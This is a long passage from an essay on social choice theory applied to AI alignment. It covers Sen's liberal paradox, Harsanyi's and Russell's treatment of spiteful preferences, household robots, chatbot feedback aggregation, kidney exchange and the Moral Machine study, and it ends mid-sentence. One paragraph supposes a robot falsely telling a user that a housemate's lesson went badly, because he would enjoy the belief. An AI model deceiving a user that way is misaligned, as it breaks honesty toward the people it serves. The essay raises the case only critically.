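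Rights and the Pareto principle never conflict, for any number of people, if each person's utility depends only on his own choice. To see why, suppose we rank outcomes by adding up the utilities, as Harsanyi does. If two outcomes differ only in what I read, the totals differ only by the change in my utility, so the ranking follows my preference, as my right requires. If everyone prefers one outcome, its total is higher, so the ranking also satisfies the Pareto principle.

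The proviso excludes some ordinary tastes, though. Geist reports an example from Gaertner and colleagues (1992). In a version with shirts, two people each choose white or blue. The first wants to match the second, and the second wants to be different. Whatever they are wearing, one of them wants to change. So if each person's preference about his own shirt settles the ranking, their rights form a cycle even without the Pareto principle.

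Sen defines a right as a guarantee that the group's ranking will follow your preference over certain outcomes. Some economists conclude that this is a bad definition, and define a right instead as the freedom to choose among permitted actions, whatever others do. Suppose the first person picks blue without knowing that the second will pick white. He would have preferred to match, so the outcome violates his right on Sen's definition, although nobody interfered with his choice. The newer definition seems closer to what people usually mean by a right, but it still conflicts with the Pareto principle. If both readers are free to do as they like, the lewd man takes the book and the prude leaves it alone, though both would have preferred the reverse. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leads to a result that is worse for both. Gotoh, Suzumura and Yoshihara (2003),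 in *On the Libertarian Assignment of Individual Rights*, report that several natural variants of Sen's theorem still hold under the new definition.

A narrower filter would discount preferences only when they are meddling. The mathematician Julian Blau took this approach in 1975. Roughly, a person meddles when he cares more about somebody else's choice than about his own. Both men in Sen's example do this. The prude would most like no one to read the book, but he would rather read it himself than have the lewd man read it, so he minds the other man's choice more than his own. The lewd man would most like the prude to read it, and would rather read it himself than have no one read it, so he also cares more about the other man's choice.

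Geist points out two problems with discounting such preferences. A rule that takes only rankings as input is no longer enough once the reasons behind them matter, and the evidence about those reasons is indirect. The prude may be worried about how the other man will behave after reading a dangerous book. That would be a concern for the prude's own safety, though one based on a doubtful belief. A system that learned from his choices would have difficulty identifying his reasons, as it would with the votes against the bar.

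Either filter also leaves both men with an outcome they like less than an available alternative. Chang notes that defining the Pareto principle by personal preferences alone removes the conflict, but he thinks a liberal theory should respect what people prefer all things considered.

### Giving up the Pareto principle

Sen himself concluded that the Pareto principle can't be a universal rule. He saw something central in the idea that a community can't reject its members' unanimous preferences. But he thought we should sometimes refuse to act on an agreement that comes from people's wishes about each other's private lives. Robert Nozick went further and gave rights priority in every case. In his view, people exercise their rights first, and society then uses a ranking to choose among the possibilities that remain.

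Giving up the Pareto principle is a serious problem for anyone who combines preferences by Harsanyi's method, since the principle is one of the assumptions that lead to his sum. Kaplow and Shavell use the conflict against rights. They claim that any measure of social welfare that gives weight to anything besides people's utilities will sometimes favour a policy that makes everyone worse off, and they conclude that fairness should have no weight. Chang answers that a theory of fairness can include the Pareto principle and rank it first. Fairness is about whose interests should give way when people disagree, and nobody has to give way when everyone prefers the same outcome. So Chang excludes external preferences when satisfying them would make somebody else worse off, but counts them when everyone gains.

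Sen also proposed a less drastic remedy, which Kotaro Suzumura developed. A liberal person may have preferences about other people's private choices without wanting those preferences to count. Suppose the prude hates the idea of the lewd man reading the book, but thinks it isn't his business and asks the town to ignore his wish. If the Pareto principle applies only to preferences that people want counted, it no longer ranks "the prude reads" above "the lewd man reads". One such person is enough to prevent the conflict, because the principle requires unanimity. Unlike Dworkin's filter, this remedy doesn't require officials to overrule anyone's preferences, but it fails if both men want their meddling wishes to count.

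### Should the two men be able to trade?

In 1974 the philosopher Allan Gibbard kept the Pareto principle but proposed that people should be able to waive their rights. Karni's *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics* describes the result as a system of alienable rights over outcomes. The prude could sign a contract to read the book on condition that the lewd man doesn't, and both would prefer that outcome to the one they would get by exercising their rights.

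The proposal looks more natural in a case described by the science website Mapping Ignorance. Alice would rather marry Bob than Charlie. Bob would rather stay single than marry Alice, but would rather marry her than see her marry Charlie. If Bob insists on his right to stay single, Alice marries Charlie, and Alice and Bob are both worse off than if they had married each other. Bob could instead ask Alice to marry him, and nobody would call that illiberal.

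The book contract has the same structure, but Sen objected to it on several grounds. One is that it would be hard to enforce, because the lewd man can't make sure that the prude reads the book. Chang cites other economists who found similar difficulties, including Karni, who showed that people can manipulate Gibbard's system by cheating. These difficulties make the trade hard to carry out, but, as Sen agreed, they don't show that it would be bad if it happened.

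He also complained that in Gibbard's system the Pareto principle always overrides personal rights. Chang replies that it does so only when the person who holds the right cares more about something else. The prude gives up his own comfort to satisfy his own wish about the other man, so nobody else's preferences override his.

Sen's more interesting objection is that the two men may not want the contract. If they think people should mind their own business, the lewd man may read the book and leave the prude in peace. Chang says this refusal shows that he prefers "the lewd man reads", so the Pareto principle no longer favours the trade. Sen denies this, arguing that a man can refuse an outcome on principle even if it would make him happier. So both men might refuse a trade that would make them happier. Whether their refusal violates the Pareto principle therefore depends on whether we define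 a preference by what a person chooses or by what would make him happy. Chang's answer seems right for policy, because there seems little reason to press the extra happiness on the lewd man if he doesn't want it on those terms.

The remaining dispute is about what liberalism requires. Sen describes good liberal practice as reading what you like and letting others read what they like. The political philosopher Brian Barry thinks liberalism protects a person's private sphere from unwanted interference, and he doesn't object if the person trades part of it away. By 1992 Sen saw no reason why people shouldn't in general be able to trade such rights, but he still doubted that two sensible people would want this contract.

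Using informed preferences could also change how we judge the trade. Suppose the prude agrees to it only because he wrongly believes the book turns its readers violent. Correcting the mistake might remove his reason to agree. Chang notes that a Pareto principle based on "true" preferences could justify forbidding a trade that both men want, or forcing on them a trade that they don't want. An AI system that acted on estimates of what people would want if informed could do either.

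Freedom of contract supports only trades that people actually make. If an AI system worked out both men's rankings and delivered the book to the prude, it would produce the same outcome as the trade, but neither man would have waived a right. The system could instead propose the trade and wait for both men to accept.

### One AI system trained on everyone's feedback

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies Sen's theorem and an older one by the economist Kenneth Arrow to chatbots trained on human feedback. He assumes that the raters represent the users perfectly, and concludes that no democratic way of combining the raters' preferences could align one system with all users.

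Arrow's theorem concerns rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. Such a rule may seem reasonable if it respects the Pareto principle, never produces a cycle (A above B, B above C, C above A), and ranks any two options without regard to how people rank a third. Arrow proved that any rule that meets these conditions for every combination of individual rankings makes one person a dictator, whose strict preferences always prevail.

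One of Mishra's examples shows how the trouble arises. In it, 30% of raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, 45% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B. In head-to-head votes, A beats B by 55 to 45, B beats C by 75 to 25, and C beats A by 70 to 30. B wins if we count only first choices. If we eliminate C, which has the fewest first choices, and pass its supporters' votes to their second choice, A wins. So two companies could train on identical opinions and get different chatbots. Mishra recommends that developers publish the voting rule they use, which seems sensible whether or not his larger conclusion holds.

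*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), which cites Mishra, instead proposes rules that choose at random. A maximal lottery sets each answer's chance of being picked so that no single answer would, on average, beat the lottery in head-to-head votes. With the percentages above, it would pick A 50% of the time, B 40% and C 10%. Arrow's theorem doesn't exclude this, because the rule picks a lottery and doesn't have to rank the three answers.

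Mishra's use of Arrow's theorem also depends on treating feedback as rankings, with no measure of how strongly people feel. Harsanyi's sum uses strengths of preference, so it can avoid Arrow's impossibility result if we can compare those strengths between people. Chatbot developers also don't usually combine people's complete rankings by vote. They fit a reward model to pooled comparisons, and the model gives each response a numerical score, so it can't rank A above B, B above C and C above A.

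But such a model may break the Pareto principle, which Mishra's argument assumes a democratic method will respect. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) treat principles such as "be helpful" and "avoid toxic language" as voters. They build on a 2024 result by Ge and colleagues about simple reward models, which score an answer by a weighted sum of its features. Even the simple model that best fits the comparisons can give a higher score to an answer that is less helpful and more toxic. Hollender and Kraiczy examine whether richer models or a different choice of comparisons would prevent this.

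Mishra draws a stronger conclusion from Sen's theorem, that a democratic method can't let more than one rater's private ethical preferences shape the system regardless of what the others want. He illustrates it with three things a chatbot could say about a political party: (1) it is fascist, (2) it is not, or (3) it is too complicated to classify. Rater A ranks them 3, 1, 2 and rater B ranks them 2, 3, 1. Mishra says that respecting each rater's rights puts 3 above 1 and 2 above 3. He thinks this conflicts with the Pareto principle, but the order 2, 3, 1 respects both rights and the only preference the raters share, which is for 3 over 1. B would have to rank them 1, 2, 3 to produce Sen's cycle.

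The slip in the example doesn't affect Sen's theorem, but the theorem supports less than Mishra claims. It shows that for any rule there is some possible set of preferences for which rights and the Pareto principle conflict. This doesn't mean the conflict will arise among actual users, let alone that a system trained on feedback "will be misaligned with every user in some dimension", as Mishra claims. The Pareto principle requires unanimity, so among millions of users it will seldom apply to a disputed answer. *Representative Social Choice* (2024) concludes more modestly that impossibility results reveal trade-offs between fairness and utility, which designers should manage openly.

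Mishra's conclusion also depends on everyone getting the same answers. If they do, a user who wants the chatbot to avoid certain stereotypes and a user who doesn't can't both get what they want, which is clear even without Sen's theorem. But one model can answer two people differently if it takes their settings into account.

Suppose the prude and the lewd man each have an account with a chatbot that can write explicit stories, and each account follows its owner's wishes, so only the lewd man gets the stories. Both men's private preferences are satisfied, which Mishra says is impossible. Sen's theorem still applies, since both men would prefer the settings to be swapped. By giving each user a system adapted to him, the company has chosen rights over the Pareto principle and sacrificed each man's wish about the other's stories.

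As a remedy, Mishra proposes building separate models for particular tasks and groups. This helps if the members of a group want the same things, but most groups contain at least two people who disagree, which is enough for Sen's theorem to apply.

Adapting the system to each user works only while nobody else sees that user's answers. Mishra mentions a student who doesn't want to encounter language in a classroom that he considers racist. If a classmate's chatbot puts its answers on a shared screen, no individual setting can satisfy both students. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) derives methods for decisions that affect more than one person. These methods maximise the sum of people's utilities while limiting how much harm any individual or group may suffer. Such a limit would protect the student from the worst language, though it wouldn't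 let him decide what appears on the screen.

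## Sadism, envy and giving ill will no weight

Separate settings can prevent conflicts between two chatbot users, but people who share a house also share its robot. Suppose a household robot serves Priya, Owen and Nora. Priya has a violin lesson at home every Sunday, worth 10 units to her. Owen dislikes Priya and enjoys seeing things go badly for her, so he asks the robot to cancel the lesson. He is calm and knows all the facts, so this is an informed preference. The robot has to decide whether to give it any weight.

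Giving each of them a separate robot could make matters worse. Rohin Shah, summarising Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019), explains that this would favour people who care little about others, because their robots could use plans that a kinder person's robot would reject. If Harriet were going to be late for a meeting with Ivan, her robot might arrange for Ivan to be even later. Harriet has nothing against Ivan, and a robot that added up everyone's preferences would avoid this by counting his wasted time. That approach works less well with Owen, because the sum would also include his pleasure in Priya's losses.

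### Russell's proposal and where it comes from

In *Human Compatible*, Russell writes one person's utility as his own well-being plus his concern for someone else's. For Owen this gives the two-person case of the formula used for the law school:

u(Owen) = p(Owen) + c × p(Priya)

Russell calls a negative c negative altruism. If Owen's is −0.6, Priya's lesson costs him 6.

In his talk slides *Provably Beneficial AI*, Russell proposes to "zero out" negative altruism, such as sadism, pride and envy. The robot would replace Owen's −0.6 with 0 and ignore his wish about the lesson, but it would still count his dinner and his sleep as much as anyone's. If Nora is fond of Priya, the robot would keep Nora's positive c.

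In his 2022 essay, Russell lists the preferences of evil individuals among the open research problems, along with goods that people value because others have less of them. The proposal is also hard to reconcile with his general approach. Gardels's *Human-Compatible AI* quotes a passage from the book in which Russell calls "putting in values" the mistake designers should avoid, because a machine should learn what each person prefers. A rule against spite is a value that designers put in, since the robot would never learn it from watching Owen.

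Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* cites Harsanyi to justify giving ill will no weight. In the chapter that Sen and Williams reprinted, Harsanyi excludes "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice" even when they are a person's true preferences. He argues that a utilitarian's duties to other people rest on general goodwill and human sympathy, and that no amount of goodwill towards X can oblige me to help him hurt Y out of sheer malice. X remains a member of the moral community, but Harsanyi excludes the hostile part of X's personality from it, so X's hostile preferences have no claim to be counted.

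Harsanyi's argument is missing a step. Somebody with goodwill towards both Owen and Priya might want Owen to enjoy himself and Priya to have her lesson, and then weigh one against the other. To exclude hostile preferences rather than weigh them, Harsanyi has to add that goodwill doesn't extend to a person's hostility. Chang quotes a 1977 book in which Harsanyi says something like this, recommending a "censored utility function" because an impartial observer would have no moral sympathy for antisocial preferences. Readers who can imagine a kind observer feeling a little sorry for a frustrated sadist won't find this decisive.

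Harsanyi also admitted he couldn't say in general which preferences to exclude. In a note, he presented his exclusion as a special case of the German philosopher Leonard Nelson's principle that we need respect only people's legitimate interests. Nelson gave no clear formal criterion of legitimacy, and neither did Harsanyi, who wrote that a satisfactory theory of legitimate interests would be a major step forward but left it for another occasion.

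### Hare and Smart would count the sadist

Some utilitarians think the exclusion is unnecessary. Chang quotes the philosopher J. J. C. Smart, who held that no pleasure is bad in itself, not even a sadist's. Smart thought we hate sadism because the sadists we know of always do harm. A utilitarian already counts the harm, and so has no reason to subtract anything more for the pleasure.

In his chapter of the Sen and Williams volume, Hare gives three reasons why a calculation that counts sadistic desires will hardly ever favour the sadist. The victim normally suffers more than the sadist enjoys. Sadists can often find substitute pleasures or even be cured. Letting them have their way also has enormous side effects. All three reasons seem to hold in Priya's house. Owen's 6 is less than her 10, the robot could offer him a film, and nobody would want to live in a house where a housemate could have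 their lessons cancelled for fun.

Hare also offers an explanation of why we still feel that the sadist's pleasure should count for nothing. In daily life we need principles that we can teach to children and apply under stress, and he wants us to hold these firmly enough to feel repugnance at breaking them. When we have time and all the facts, we can think as an archangel would, both to work out what would be best in a particular case and to choose the everyday principles. Hare says we should choose them for situations that people are likely to meet. We are unlikely to meet a fanatical Nazi whose desires outweigh all his victims' suffering, so Hare thinks our horror at satisfying him is little evidence for or against the theory.

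So Hare could give the household robot a firm rule against helping anyone hurt others for pleasure, and in most houses his robot would behave like Russell's. But Hare relies on simple rules because people lack the time, information and self-control to calculate well. A designer who thought a machine had plenty of all three might let it decide directly from the sum, and it would then count Owen's pleasure.

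Chang objects that Hare shows only that our intuitions might be mistaken in strange cases, not that they are. He reports a comparison by Sen. In one case, a government taxes a richer person to help a poorer one. In the other, it lets the poorer person torture the richer one, and the poorer one enjoys it. If each person ends up with the same utility in both cases, anyone who judges outcomes by utilities alone must call them equally good, even after long reflection.

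Even mild spite can change a decision when the options are close in value. The robot might have time to mend either Priya's bicycle, worth 5 to her, or Nora's lamp, worth 4 to Nora. Owen's ill will reduces the bicycle's value to the household to 2, so the robot mends the lamp. Chang gives political examples, such as xenophobia in a close decision about immigration or trade.

### Why a discount isn't enough

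Chang's reply to Hare, that many mild Nazis can outweigh a few victims, can be put as a ratio. Suppose each persecutor gains g from a policy and each victim loses L. With N persecutors and V victims, the sum favours persecution when

N × g > V × L, or N/V > L/g

For any fixed g and L, there is some ratio of persecutors to victims at which maximizing total preference satisfaction requires persecution. Harsanyi raised this objection to Hare in a 1988 essay on malevolent preferences, which Chang cites. He wrote that, with enough Nazis per Jew, a utilitarian who counts every preference would have to conclude that the best policy is to kill all the Jews.

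If each persecutor gains 1 and each victim loses 1,000, a discount on malice changes only the size of the crowd:

| Weight given to malice | Persecutors per victim at which persecution wins |
|---|---|
| 1 | More than 1,000 |
| 0.1 | More than 10,000 |
| 0.01 | More than 100,000 |
| 0 | No number is enough |

Hare thought the necessary ratio would be close to fantasy. Chang doubts this, given how violent ethnic hatred can be. The ratios in the table look quite ordinary online, where a million people can watch one person's humiliation and each enjoy it slightly. Such a crowd will never arise for a household robot, but might arise daily for a system that chooses what millions of people see.

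Hare also replied in 1988 that in all actual cases it is better to steer institutions against harmful pleasures and hope that people lose the taste for them. Chang answers that we would still oppose genocide even if we knew the taste for it was permanent. A further worry is that we may not want an AI system to change people's tastes.

A robot could instead cap the total credit it gives to malice, however many people share it. A cap of 500 would protect the victims in the table, but malice could still justify any policy that harmed a single victim by less than 500.

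An AI system could give malice a negative weight instead of zero. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) deliberately uses a version of Harsanyi's theorem that permits negative weights, so if everyone except a sociopath is indifferent, the group's ranking may be the opposite of his. But in Harsanyi's theorem a weight applies to everything a person wants, so a robot that gave Owen a negative weight would have a reason to frustrate even his harmless preferences, such as how he likes his toast. If it reversed only the hostile part of his utility, Priya's interests would count 1.6 times as much as anybody else's, and having an enemy would become an advantage. Giving the hostile part zero weight avoids both results.

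### Envy, punishment and affection

Pride and envy are harder to remove than sadism because they concern the gap between two people. Suppose Owen has nothing against Priya but wants to be better off than she is, and feels the gap between them at a rate of 0.5. Then

u(Owen) = p(Owen) + 0.5 × (p(Owen) − p(Priya)) = 1.5 × p(Owen) − 0.5 × p(Priya)

If a robot replaced the −0.5 with 0 but left a weight of 1.5 on Owen's own interests, it would reward him for being envious, so it also has to reduce the 1.5 to 1. If Priya compares herself with Owen at the same rate, her envy and pride cancel his, and the total is p(Owen) + p(Priya) with or without a filter. The filter therefore matters most when the comparison is one-sided, as when a whole street envies one family.

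Some goods are valuable largely because of rank. Priya may want to be first violin in her orchestra because she would play the solos, which is a personal preference even though someone else misses out. She may also want to sit in front of a rival. To separate these motives, the robot could ask whether she would be as happy if they shared the solos. That test fails for a race, where winning means others lose, and a strict filter would give the robot no reason to help anyone win one. The robot might do better to count the wish to win but restrict the means, so that it helps Priya practise but won't damage her rival's violin.

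By excluding envy, Russell's filter also removes one of Hare's two utilitarian arguments for keeping incomes fairly equal: that inequality produces envy, hatred and malice, which make people miserable. It leaves his other argument, that extra money does more for people who have little.

Suppose Priya steals 300 pounds from Nora. Nora wants her money back, a lock on her door, and Priya punished. The first two wishes are personal. The third would make Priya worse off, so in the formula it looks like Owen's spite, and Harsanyi's list of antisocial preferences includes resentment. But unlike Owen, Nora would drop her wish if Priya turned out to be innocent. Harsanyi's argument is about people who hurt others out of *sheer* ill will, so it doesn't clearly apply to her. A utilitarian can ignore Nora's wish and still favour punishing thieves, because everybody has a personal interest in deterring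 theft, but he leaves out the value to Nora of seeing justice done. Whether Russell's robot would leave it out too depends on whether it looks for negative numbers in the formula or for malicious motives.

Affection raises the opposite difficulty, because Russell still counts preferences that come from it, which gives extra weight to people who are well liked. Harsanyi's 1977 book and the reprinted chapter exclude only hostile preferences, but according to Chang, by the 1988 essay he agreed with Dworkin that altruistic preferences should be excluded too.

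Sobel (1998), in *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration*, argues that altruists lose out when we treat all their preferences as part of their own well-being. For example, a robot that tried to keep the household equally satisfied would count Priya's gains as gains for Nora too, and so would do less for Nora herself. But if the robot screens out Nora's concern for others, it ignores much of what matters to her. Someone may care more about saving 10,000 acres of rainforest than about a boost to her career, and may not want a moral theory to count only the career on her behalf.

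Sobel's solution is to let each informed person decide where to put the weight she is due, once she understands how it will be combined with everyone else's. Nora could put some of hers on Priya's lessons without getting more weight than the others. In this simple form, the principle would also let Owen put all his weight on Priya's misfortune, so it would need a filter for malice too.

### Minding and caring

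The economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who objected that counting concern for others counts their welfare more than once, would still count some of what people feel about each other. He distinguishes two effects. In the minding effect, Nora becomes happier because she sees Priya happy. In the concerning effect, Nora wants Priya to do well beyond any happiness it brings Nora, and would make some sacrifice for it even if she never learned the result. Ng would include minding and exclude concern because he thinks happiness is what ultimately matters.

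Suppose the lesson is worth 10 to Priya, makes Nora happier by 2, and is worth another 3 to Nora out of pure concern for Priya. Adding up preferences gives 15, Ng's method gives 12, and Dworkin's gives 10. Ng leaves out the 3 because it only repeats part of Priya's gain, but counts the 2 because it is a second person's happiness.

Ng developed the distinction for altruism. Extending it to ill will gives almost the reverse of Russell's filter. Owen's gloating is a real pleasure, so it counts. An enemy's wish for Priya to fail would get no weight if the enemy would feel nothing when she did. A robot that counted Owen's pleasure would also have a reason to tell him, falsely, that her lesson had gone badly, because he would enjoy it just as much if he only believed it had happened.

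The same extension favours people who are distressed by how others live over people who calmly disapprove. If two neighbours think a novel immoral, but only one feels ill at the thought of somebody reading it, the extension would count that neighbour's distress but not the other's conviction. This gives people a reason to become distressed, or to claim that they are.

Chang describes a harsher case from Bernard Williams, in which most citizens are so prejudiced against a small minority that they find it very disagreeable just to know the minority is there. Their discomfort counts as minding, so Ng's distinction would not exclude it. Williams suggests that utilitarians ignore discomfort that comes only from views that are irrational by utilitarian standards. Sen and Williams report that the economist James Mirrlees would ignore some distress of this kind when the person "could just decide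 not to be unhappy". That seems fair to the man who reads the novel, but a robot would have trouble finding out whether his neighbour could decide not to be unhappy.

### Three motives, one request

All these proposals assume that the robot knows why people want things. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes welfare preferences, which concern only a person's own welfare, from all-things-considered preferences, which include moral and social concerns, and from elicited preferences, which are whatever a training method collects. These three may differ, and Harsanyi's theorem applies most naturally to welfare preferences. But Owen's choices reveal his total utility without showing which parts are personal and which are external.

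Suppose the robot sees that Owen will give up a treat worth 5 to him to stop Priya's lesson, but not one worth 7. It concludes, correctly, that stopping the lesson is worth about 6 to him. He may hate the noise, he may want Priya to be miserable, or he may think it wrong to play music on a Sunday. All three motives would lead him to make the same request and give up the same amount. To tell them apart, the robot needs situations in which they would lead him to act differently. The table shows how bad each event would be for Owen under each motive.

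| What happens | He hates the noise | He wants Priya to do badly | He thinks Sunday music wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her usual lesson at home | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| The same lesson at her teacher's house | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| A lesson at home that is worth only 5 to her | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| A stranger's child has the lesson at the house | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Her usual lesson, moved to a weekday | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The robot could learn a lot by offering to move the lesson. If Owen is delighted when the lesson moves to the teacher's house, noise was probably the trouble. If he wants it stopped there too but doesn't mind a stranger's child playing in the living room, he probably has something against Priya. The robot could also offer him a choice whose result he would never hear about, which could help to separate minding from the colder kind of ill will.

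This evidence works only if the robot assumes that Owen's personal preferences concern what happens to Owen. Without that assumption, it could treat "living with someone who fails at the violin" as a good that he enjoys, like a quiet room, and every row would fit purely personal tastes. Owen's choices therefore can't supply the assumption, so somebody has to. Dworkin's distinction had the same weakness, because he never said exactly what counts as a good for oneself.

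People also have a reason to disguise their motives. Once Owen learns that the robot ignores spite, he will complain about the noise instead. As in any assistance game, he acts knowing that the robot is learning from him. The robot can make the disguise harder to keep up by fixing the problem he claims to have. If it moves the lesson, he must either accept or invent another complaint, and to be convincing he would also have to object when the stranger's child plays. If Owen is clever, though, he would choose a complaint that has no easy remedy.

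So the robot will usually be unsure, and its uncertainty weakens the filter. Suppose it runs a whole apartment building and thinks there is a 1% chance that any given complaint about Priya's lesson is really about noise. If it maximises expected utility, it gives each complaint a weight of 0.01 × 6 = 0.06. More than 166 complaints would then outweigh her 10, even if every one of them were spiteful. The filter is meant to give malice no weight, but under uncertainty it only reduces that weight. Better evidence about motives would raise the number of complaints needed. A fixed right of Dworkin's kind would protect her lesson whatever the motives, but it would also override complaints from neighbours who really can't sleep.

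### Disapproval is not ill will

Suppose the robot does find out everyone's motives. Owen and Nora think Sunday music is wrong, and Priya's lesson is worth −6 to each of them. Neither wishes her any harm, so their objection doesn't appear in c, and Russell's filter has nothing to remove. The total is 10 − 12 = −2, so Russell's robot cancels the lesson. Dworkin's filter removes disapproval as well as ill will, so Dworkin's robot lets her play. If Owen and Nora had objected out of spite, both robots would have let her play.

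Harsanyi's argument doesn't obviously extend to disapproval, since people who disapprove may have goodwill. A parent who wants to stop a daughter from drinking, for example, may be acting out of love. We could still exclude disapproval but would need a different reason, such as Dworkin's claim that nobody should lose out because others think his way of life is wrong.

Russell told Gardels that a machine which adds up everyone's utilities will automatically respect different cultures, because an action that affects only Chinese people will reflect Chinese values, and likewise for Americans. But if disapproval counts, hardly any action affects only one group, because people disapprove of what others do far away.

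Russell does put an upper bound on the weight religious beliefs can have. If someone's religious belief requires killing you, he says, we would hold that your right to life trumps the belief every time. He needs this limit in addition to his filter because the believer may bear you no ill will. A bound on each believer's weight wouldn't be enough, because a large congregation could still outweigh you. To hold every time, the right has to work like one of Dworkin's trumps and override the belief however much total weight it has. Russell's example leaves open what a machine should do when the belief requires only that Priya stop playing on Sundays.

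## Kidney allocation and driverless cars guided by public opinion

Owen and Nora live with Priya, so some of their preferences are about their own Sundays. Several research teams, however, have built decision systems by asking members of the public, who had nothing at stake, which of two strangers should get a kidney or survive a crash. Almost all the preferences such a system learns are about what should happen to other people.

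### From a survey to a matching rule

Many people who need a kidney know someone who is willing to give one but isn't a medical match. A kidney exchange lets these pairs trade donors, so each donor gives to the other pair's patient. Algorithms choose the trades in the United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands, and committees often set the priorities the algorithms use.

In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) tried taking the priorities from the public instead. They first asked 100 online workers to name four traits that a kidney allocation policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Age came up most often as a trait to consider (80 mentions for, 10 against), though the instructions had used it as an example. Health behaviour, such as diet and drug use, came next (53 to 5), followed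 by general health (44 to 9). The researchers kept these three and dropped less popular traits, such as having dependants or a criminal record.

Another 289 workers then compared eight invented patients in all 28 possible pairs. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk alcohol either once a month or five times a day before diagnosis, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. The survey took seven minutes on average, or about 15 seconds a pair.

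To turn the answers into weights, the researchers gave each patient i a score pᵢ, chosen so that the following formula fitted the answers as well as possible:

P(i chosen over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

This is the choice model from the discussion of clicks, with p standing for exp(β·u).

| Patient | Share of comparisons won | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 30, light drinker, no cancer | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30, light drinker, cancer in remission | 77% | 0.236 |
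| 30, heavy drinker, no cancer | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70, light drinker, no cancer | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30, heavy drinker, cancer in remission | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70, light drinker, cancer in remission | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70, heavy drinker, no cancer | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70, heavy drinker, cancer in remission | 6% | 0.003 |

By these scores, the odds against a heavy drinker competing with an otherwise identical light drinker are between 6 and 10 to one. The odds against a patient are lower for cancer in remission (3 or 4 to one) and higher for being 70 (9 to 14 to one).

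The adapted algorithm first finds the largest number of transplants the pool allows, considering only medical compatibility. Then, among the solutions that reach that number, it picks the one with the highest total score. It therefore never reduces the number of transplants to favour a light drinker. Suppose a patient with type A blood has a type B donor, and two patients with type B blood each have a type A donor. The first patient can trade donors with only one of the other two, and the algorithm picks the one with the higher score.

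Freedman and colleagues ran a simulation of five years of matching 20 times. About 61.7% of pairs found a match with or without the scores. Every type of patient did about equally well without the scores, but when they were used, the top-ranked patients found matches nearly twice as often as the bottom-ranked ones. The top three types in the table gained, including the young heavy drinkers without cancer, and the bottom three, all aged 70, lost. Nearly all of the effect was on pairs that are hard to match because the patient has type O blood or the donor has type AB, so an old heavy drinker in an easily matched pair lost almost nothing.

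Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, objected that these scores don't measure the value of a transplant. If people pick a young patient over an old one 90% of the time, it doesn't follow that saving the young one is worth nine times as much. Freedman and colleagues had the same doubt, so they kept the same order but used evenly spaced weights from 1 down to 0.993, and got almost the same matches.

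That answers the objection but raises another. If only the order matters, drinkers would miss out on about as many kidneys when a bare majority is against them as when an overwhelming majority is.

### Forty million judgements about a crash

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, used a website to put moral dilemmas to a far larger public. In each one, a driverless car's brakes have failed, and it will kill one group or another depending on whether it swerves. More than two million people from 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million decisions, in ten languages. A session usually had 13 dilemmas. These varied the species, number, age, sex, fitness and social status of those at risk, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, whether they were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve to spare them.

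The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters' chance of being spared was 49 percentage points higher than old characters'. The preference for executives over homeless people was weaker but clear. The preference for people crossing legally over jaywalkers was moderate, and about equally strong in the researchers' three cultural groups of countries. In the ranking of characters, the criminal came between the dog and the cat.

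People in countries with more unequal incomes had a stronger preference for sparing high-status characters. Awad and colleagues suggest that living with inequality may shape people's moral views, or that egalitarian norms may affect both inequality and those views. A carmaker that trained its cars on local opinion would therefore sell cars that favoured the rich most in the most unequal countries. People in richer countries with stronger legal institutions were less inclined to spare jaywalkers, perhaps because they are more used to seeing others follow rules.

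Anyone could take part, so the sample may not match any country's population. Awad and colleagues reply that the data seem reliable because the differences between countries fit established cultural patterns, but they tell policymakers not to treat the results as decisive. They also grant that the dilemmas were unrealistic because they treated it as certain who was in front of the car and who would die.

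Participants also had to choose one group and couldn't answer that a difference shouldn't matter. Suppose 49% of people always spare the young, while 51% think age is irrelevant and choose on other grounds, which favour each side equally often. The young would then survive 74.5% of the time and the old 25.5%, a gap of 49 points. Awad and colleagues' result is therefore consistent with most people not wanting cars to consider age at all.

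### Averaging 1.3 million voters

Noothigattu and colleagues used Moral Machine data to build a system that could make the choice itself. It has four steps:

1. Collect comparisons. They had about 18.3 million from 1.3 million people, or roughly 14 each.
2. Fit a model to each voter. The model gives a weight to each feature of an outcome, such as the number of girls, executives or dogs involved and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. An outcome's score is the sum of its features multiplied by their weights.
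3. Average all the voters' weights into a single set, because a car in an emergency has no time to consult a million models.
4. In a dilemma, score each option with the average weights and choose the highest.

Noothigattu and colleagues intend the fourth step only for cases in which every technical way to avoid the dilemma has failed and the law doesn't settle it. They also prove that, under their assumptions about how voters choose, the same option wins under many common voting rules, so designers needn't argue about which of these rules to use.

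To test the averaging, they compared its choices with the result of a vote among the fitted models. The two agreed in 98.2% of cases with two options and 95.1% of cases with ten. This shows that averaging loses little, but not that the models represent the voters well. In simulations with 30 comparisons per voter, the fitted models picked the right winner 84.3% of the time, and Moral Machine users supplied only about half as many comparisons each. The team argues that mistakes should largely cancel out across so many people. They also point to a Pittsburgh food charity where a few dozen people with a stake in its work answered up to 100 comparisons each, and the resulting models predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy.

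Mathematically, the system is close to Harsanyi's. If βᵢ is voter i's set of weights and x is an outcome, the average score is

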